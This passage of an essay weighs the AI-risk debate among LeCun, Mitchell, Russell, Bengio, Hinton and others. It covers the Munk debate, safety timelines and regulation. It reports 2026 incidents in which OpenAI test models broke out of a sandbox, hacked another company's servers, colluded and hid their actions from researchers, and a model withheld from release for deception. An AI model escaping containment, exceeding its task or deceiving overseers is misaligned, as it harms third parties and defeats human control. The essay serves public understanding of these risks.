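LeCun doubts that companies would release dangerous machines, because customers wouldn't want them. His example is the nuclear-powered car, which people seriously considered in the 1950s and abandoned as too dangerous. He told Griffiths that if nobody can make superhuman AI safe, "we're just not going to build it."

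Tegmark thought the evidence already contradicted this. He said researchers had long advised developers not to connect powerful systems to the internet or teach them to program or manipulate people, and commercial pressure had led companies to ignore the advice. The nuclear car is also a favourable example because the danger would have been obvious to the driver, whereas governments did build nuclear weapons, which mainly endanger other people.

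### The Toronto debate

The 2023 debate in Toronto was one of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Before the debate, 67% of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for votes by email. Early reports put the final vote at 61% to 39% in favour of Bengio and Tegmark, but the official tally was 64% to 36%.

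LeCun and Mitchell won the debate because its format awards victory to the side that gains votes. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. But the votes show only the net change, which would also be 3 points if 10% had switched one way and 7% the other. Von Wendt, who agrees with Bengio and Tegmark, notes that nobody knows how many people answered the email. If 500 did, chance could easily have moved the result by two points.

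The winners, Mitchell and LeCun, disagreed about AI. Mitchell told Griffiths that current systems had no desires or agency of their own, and she saw no evidence that AI would soon be able to replace people in every part of life. LeCun expected superhuman machines but thought people would make them obedient. If a laboratory built a superhuman machine tomorrow, it would weaken Mitchell's reasons for calm much more than LeCun's.

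Mitchell and LeCun also had different answers to the fear that someone might deliberately use AI to do harm. Mitchell considered this the only plausible route to disaster, but doubted that AI would make existing threats much worse, because modern societies have many layers of protection. LeCun thought that well-meaning people would always have better AI, since there are more of them and they have more money. He told Fridman that if Vladimir Putin built a system to influence how Americans vote, it would have to get past each voter's own AI assistant, which would treat it as spam.

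This is reasonable for propaganda, but some attacks are much easier to carry out than to defend against. Someone who wants to spread a disease has to release it only once, while the defenders may have to vaccinate billions of people. LeCun pointed out in 2019 that a virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one. He was explaining how people might disable a superintelligent machine, but the example also shows that the more intelligent side doesn't always win.

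### How each side read the incidents of 2026

In the 2019 exchange LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, so there was little for Russell's argument to apply to. That had changed by July 2026, when OpenAI announced that models it was testing had got out of an isolated environment and broken into another company's servers. Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting the development of smarter AI, called the incident "a warning shot" (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). In September OpenAI disclosed further incidents, some of which happened after it had added extra safeguards.

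LeCun told Forlini on 1 October that he had "zero concerns" about these incidents, which he considered "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, but the closed test environments, or sandboxes, were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible for the July incident.

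Hinton said the agents had been told to work out how to exploit a software flaw, but they also worked together and hid what they were doing from the researchers without being told to. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called the incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. He told the news agency AFP that month that humanity was already losing control, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

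LeCun's explanation is closer to Russell's than it sounds. OpenAI had asked for advanced attacks in a test, and the models apparently targeted a real company because it had information they needed. Nobody had given them the goal of harming that company. Breaking in was a useful step towards the goal they did have, just as pressing the button is for the coffee robot.

The two sides differ over what better containment can achieve. In 2023 LeCun reassured Griffiths that developers would keep early systems in a sandbox, where they could turn them off. Three years later, one of the richest AI companies built a sandbox that failed to contain its AI fully, and its first repairs were not enough. LeCun can fairly say that others could build a better one, but his confidence then depends on companies being competent as well as on engineers knowing what to do. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher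 also blamed the laboratories' poor understanding of cybersecurity, and considered it one of the main reasons AI might do great harm.

Some commentators objected to the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that it makes software sound human and obscures more important issues. Mitchell had found a similar problem in 2023, when newspapers reported that GPT-4 had hired a worker and lied to get past a CAPTCHA. She found that a person had suggested hiring someone and typed in every step, and that GPT-4 couldn't use the web. Her doubts about that story were justified, but they don't apply to 2026, when the agents reached real servers and their own developer reported it.

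In Seoul, LeCun said that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity, and that developers could adjust LLMs so that they don't give dangerous answers. The incidents show that today's systems can cause harm nobody intended. They don't contradict his first claim, which is only about current AI, because breaking into a company is far easier than controlling humanity.

OpenAI later scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. LeCun could cite the same decision as an example of developers finding and correcting a fault before anyone got hurt. The decision gives his view some support, though tests can miss deception. In November, Russell was still asking who would stay in control as agents gained autonomy, according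 to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026).

### Does the case for safety work depend on the date?

Russell argued in *Human Compatible* that safety work should start at once even if AGI was some eighty years away. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers had found a large asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take. Bengio made the same argument to Griffiths, saying that work should start whether superhuman AI was three years away or thirty, and pointed to how little governments had done about climate change in several decades.

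Astronomers would know when the asteroid was due, but the date of AGI's arrival is uncertain. If safety research needed 15 years and AGI were certain to arrive in 2060, researchers could wait until 2045. Uncertainty about the date strengthens Russell's case, because someone who can't tell whether AGI will arrive in 2035 or 2060 has to start early or risk being late.

LeCun's main objection is that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it works. He told Griffiths that trying to do so would be like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. In the 2019 exchange he said that until somebody had the beginnings of a design, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

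Early safety work can be wasted. Someone who had spent the 1980s making rule-based programs safe would have learned little that applied to LLMs. Russell answered that his argument covers any machine that pursues a fixed goal, so he doesn't need to know how the machine will pursue it. This is a good defence of research into goals and off switches, but it is less convincing for work that depends on the details of a particular system, such as a test for deception.

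LeCun's comparison has also become awkward for him. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, nine years after 1930, the date he chose. If human-level AI arrives within the ten years he mentioned at Davos, developers are now about as far from it as engineers were from jet aircraft in 1930, when it was not too early to start work.

Premature regulation can do more damage than wasted research. Suppose a government requires a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. If better algorithms cut the computing needed to a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after five years a developer could train an equally capable model with 1/243 of the computing and without a licence. The law would still burden companies that used a lot of computing for harmless purposes.

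LeCun thinks that by far the biggest danger is that safety rules will leave AI in the hands of a few companies. He told Fridman that if people keep powerful systems secret because they seem too dangerous to share, those companies will control nearly all the information people receive. He wants developers to publish their models instead. Bengio also warned in 2019 against letting any person, company or AI have too much power, but he wants institutions and treaties to prevent it, with guardrails like those for nuclear weapons. Publishing a model spreads power more widely, but nobody can withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

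The warnings themselves may do harm. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls "superintelligence" a science-fiction term. He doesn't mind people discussing it, but thinks letting it dominate public debate is very harmful to technology and to young people. LeCun complained to Forlini that executives who say AI could kill everyone have terrified the public.

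These drawbacks apply much more to restrictions than to research. A few hundred researchers studying off switches would not stop anybody from building a useful product, so even a small chance of AGI arriving early could justify paying them. A ban on training larger models would have far greater drawbacks, and the case for it depends heavily on how likely the danger is and how soon it could come. Hinton wants something in between. He says regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, and he wants the government to have independent evaluators test new models.

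### People who don't fit either side

Gary Marcus doubts that AGI is near but wants strict regulation. In May 2023 he told a US Senate committee that AI systems should have to pass a safety review before companies released them widely, as new medicines do. The two views are consistent because millions of people may trust an unreliable system.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation, which is almost exactly LeCun's argument. In November 2026 he nevertheless signed a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers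 to people who want AI to develop faster. Someone could sign because they object to a company doing what it says is dangerous, so Pinker's signature doesn't show that he now expects a takeover.

Sceptics also disagree about why AI companies talk about extinction. Mitchell told Griffiths in 2023 that saying your system could destroy humanity was great marketing. In 2026 LeCun called it "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Safety researchers also disagree about what to do. Soares wants companies to stop making AI smarter, while Hinton says the point of regulation is not to stop development. Bengio has founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build safe advanced AI, with CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany.

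The table arranges people by when they expect AGI, or something close to it, and how dangerous they think it will be. They made these predictions in different years and used different definitions of AGI. Russell's prediction is from 2019, and Mitchell's view of the danger is from 2023.

| Expected date | Doubts that AI will take over or wipe people out | Wants strong rules without predicting a takeover | Fears a takeover or extinction |
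|---|---|---|---|
| By about 2030 | The people Ajeya Cotra describes, who expect AGI soon but think its effects will be slow | — | The AI Futures Project |
| Roughly the 2030s, or a few years either side | Yann LeCun | Gary Marcus | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Toby Ord |
| Much later, or no date given | Melanie Mitchell, Steven Pinker, Michael I. Jordan | Arvind Narayanan, who wants to regulate full self-improvement | Stuart Russell |
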